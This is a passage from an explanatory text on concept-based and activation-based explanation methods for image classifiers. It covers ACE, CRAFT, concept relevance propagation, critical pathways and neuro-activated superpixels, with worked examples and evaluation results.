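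An image can also have many region explanations, as with the tennis photograph labelled "racket". They can all be true, because more than one piece of an image can be sufficient for the label. By contrast, two explanations that give the same neurons different roles compete with each other.

### Combining superpixels with concepts: ACE

Several methods use the picture to show where the evidence is and the network's activations to show what that evidence is. In 2019, Amirata Ghorbani and colleagues published one of the first, ACE (automatic concept-based explanations), which finds examples for TCAV without a person choosing them.

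ACE takes photographs of one category, such as police vans, and divides each into superpixels of several sizes. It enlarges every superpixel to the size of a full picture, fills the surroundings with grey, and records the network's activations. It then groups superpixels with similar activations, so wheels from different vans should end up together even if their colours differ. After removing outliers and rare groups, it treats each remaining group as examples of one concept and computes that concept's TCAV score. In the basketball photographs, the players' jerseys scored higher than the ball.

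Ghorbani and colleagues showed 30 people sets of six image segments, five from one group and one from another. The participants identified the odd one out 99% of the time, compared with 97% for concepts labelled by hand. People therefore found the groups coherent, but the test did not measure whether the groups matched how the network reached its answers or helped anyone predict them.

ACE needs activations and gradients, so it can't explain a black-box model. Its scores describe a whole category, so a high score for jerseys doesn't show that a jersey mattered in a particular photograph. It also shares some of LIME's problems. The network has to process superpixels on grey backgrounds, and no superpixel can represent a sepia tone or the arrangement of features in a face.

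### Where and what: CRAFT and concept relevance propagation

CRAFT, from a 2023 paper by Thomas Fel and colleagues, replaces superpixels with rectangular crops. It takes many crops from photographs that the network assigns to one category and collects their activations at one layer into a table $A$, with a row for each crop. It then looks for two smaller tables with no negative entries whose product is close to $A$:

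$$A \approx U W^{\top}, \qquad U \geq 0,\; W \geq 0$$

Each column of $W$ is a concept direction, and each row of $U$ gives the amount of each concept in a crop. Because no entry is negative, concepts can only add to one another. To show what a concept is, CRAFT presents the user with the crops that contain the most of it. If a concept looks too broad, CRAFT can split it by repeating the procedure on an earlier layer.

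To measure a concept's importance, CRAFT varies the amounts in $U$ at random, runs the rest of the network and records the score $Y$. The importance of concept $k$ is its total Sobol index, the share of the variation in $Y$ that involves concept $k$, alone or in combination with others:

$$S_k = \frac{E\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid \text{all concepts except } k)\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

We can compare this index with LIME's coefficients by treating the two bicycle wheels as concepts that are randomly on or off. For the both-or-neither detector, the variance of the output is 1/4. When wheel B is fixed, the variance is still 1/4 because A alone decides the output, so A's index is 1. For the detector that needs both wheels, varying A has no effect when B is off and gives a variance of 1/4 when B is on. The average is 1/8, and dividing it by the total variance of 3/16 gives A an index of 2/3.

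| Detector | LIME coefficient of each wheel, equal weights | Sobol index of each wheel |
|---|---|---|
| Needs both | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Needs either | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Needs both or neither | 0 | 1 |

The index detects the case that LIME misses, but it still cannot distinguish "both" from "either". It also has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a concept raises or lowers the score.

Finally, CRAFT uses an attribution method to trace each concept back to the pixels, which gives a heatmap for each concept. Fel argues in his thesis that concept methods first learn a dictionary of concepts and then estimate each concept's importance, implicitly using attribution. If so, they can inherit both the instability of learned dictionaries and the weaknesses of attribution scores.

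Fel and colleagues tested CRAFT on the three prediction tasks that Colin and colleagues had used for heatmaps. It helped people more than ACE or any of the heatmaps did on the huskies and the leaves, but no method did better than no explanation at all on the foxes. This counts against the view that heatmaps failed on the foxes only because they show where to look but not what to look for, since CRAFT shows both. Its concepts may have missed what separated the two kinds of fox, or the classifier may have relied on something people could not recognise.

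Concept relevance propagation, which Reduan Achtibat and colleagues published in 2023, starts from the decision on a single photograph. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the class score among the neurons of the last hidden layer and works back to the pixels. In its simplest form, each neuron $j$ passes its relevance $R_j$ to the neurons $i$ below it in proportion to their contributions $c_{ij}$:

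$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{c_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} c_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

A neuron with relevance 0.6 and two inputs that contributed 2 and 1 passes 0.4 to the first and 0.2 to the second. Concept relevance propagation stops at a chosen layer, keeps the relevance of one channel (the neurons that apply one filter across the picture), sets the rest to zero and then continues to the pixels. This produces a heatmap of where that channel's evidence lies in the picture.

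To show what the channel detects, the method displays the pictures in which the channel was most relevant to the output, instead of those that activated it most. This avoids naming a channel after pictures in which it was active but didn't affect the output. But a channel that responds to both snouts and teapots may still yield a mixed set of pictures.

The method needs the network's weights and activations, and a set of example pictures. The choice of propagation rule also matters. Khakzar and colleagues report that randomising the network's weights does not change the map produced by one version of layer-wise relevance propagation.

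### Critical pathways

Khakzar and colleagues propose to find the neurons that mattered for one photograph and use only these to make a heatmap. They call such a set of neurons a critical pathway. In the simpler of their two versions, a neuron with activation $a$ contributes

$$c = \left| a\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial a} \right|$$

to the score $f$. A neuron with activation 2 and gradient 0.3 therefore contributes 0.6, which is roughly how much the score would change without it. An inactive neuron contributes nothing, so the method avoids the pathways of previously inactive neurons that other searches found. It keeps the neurons with the largest contributions, holds all others at their values for this photograph, and computes the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels.

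With the other neurons held fixed, the network is exactly linear in some neighbourhood of the photograph, so the gradient is constant there. The proof shows that this neighbourhood exists but not how large it is, so the gradient map may be stable only over a tiny region. The map also describes the network with those neurons fixed instead of the one that made the decision.

The maps passed the sanity check with random weights. In the remove-and-retrain test on two image datasets, they did much better than integrated gradients computed on pixels and about as well as Grad-CAM. Khakzar and colleagues suggest that neurons work better than pixels because each neuron covers a group of related pixels, and because zero is a more natural "off" value for a neuron than black is for a pixel. The method uses weights, activations and gradients, but its output is still a map of where the evidence lies and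 doesn't show what the selected neurons detect.

### Superpixels drawn from the network's activations

Boubekki, Fadel and Mair (2024), in *Leveraging Activations for Superpixel Explanations*, address the complaint that Quickshift and SLIC draw boundaries without regard to the network. They stretch the activation grids of several layers to the same size, so that every pixel has a list of numbers from each layer. They rescale these lists so that no layer dominates, join each pixel's lists into one, and sort the pixels into a chosen number of clusters, often five. Connected pixels in the same cluster form a neuro-activated superpixel.

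In a photograph of a person beside a car, clustering with five clusters put the person in the same superpixel as the wheels. The network had no category for people, and Boubekki and colleagues infer from the grouping that the network did not treat her as relevant. This inference is risky because she got her own superpixel when more clusters were used. The clustering also starts at random, so the boundaries vary between runs. A deterministic alternative exists but takes much more computation.

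Boubekki and colleagues averaged existing heatmaps over their superpixels and used the result to draw boxes around birds. These are the percentages of photographs in which the box matched the correct one closely (an overlap of at least 70%):

| Heatmap | ResNet18, alone | ResNet18, with new superpixels | VGG16, alone | VGG16, with new superpixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 9.9 | 12.3 | 9.7 | 10.6 |
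| Grad-CAM++ (a variant of Grad-CAM) | 9.9 | 31.0 | 29.2 | 42.9 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 24.0 | 33.0 | 44.9 | 36.7 |

Boubekki and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent across heatmaps and networks, but relevance propagation on VGG16 got worse by 8.2 points. Maps also score higher on the test for covering the bird, where people expect the evidence to be. When the researchers instead hid the least important regions first and tracked the score, the new superpixels and SLIC's gave similar results.

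All these methods give up black-box access, and a team that replaces its network has to find the concepts, pathways or superpixels again.

But an engineer with white-box access may find something she would not have thought to test. When Boubekki and colleagues clustered the activations for all the training photographs of birds, one cluster contained heads, tails and eyes, but also a watermark. This does not prove that the watermark affected the network's answers. The engineer can check by erasing it from the photographs that have it, pasting it onto others and seeing whether the scores change, which she can do without white-box access.
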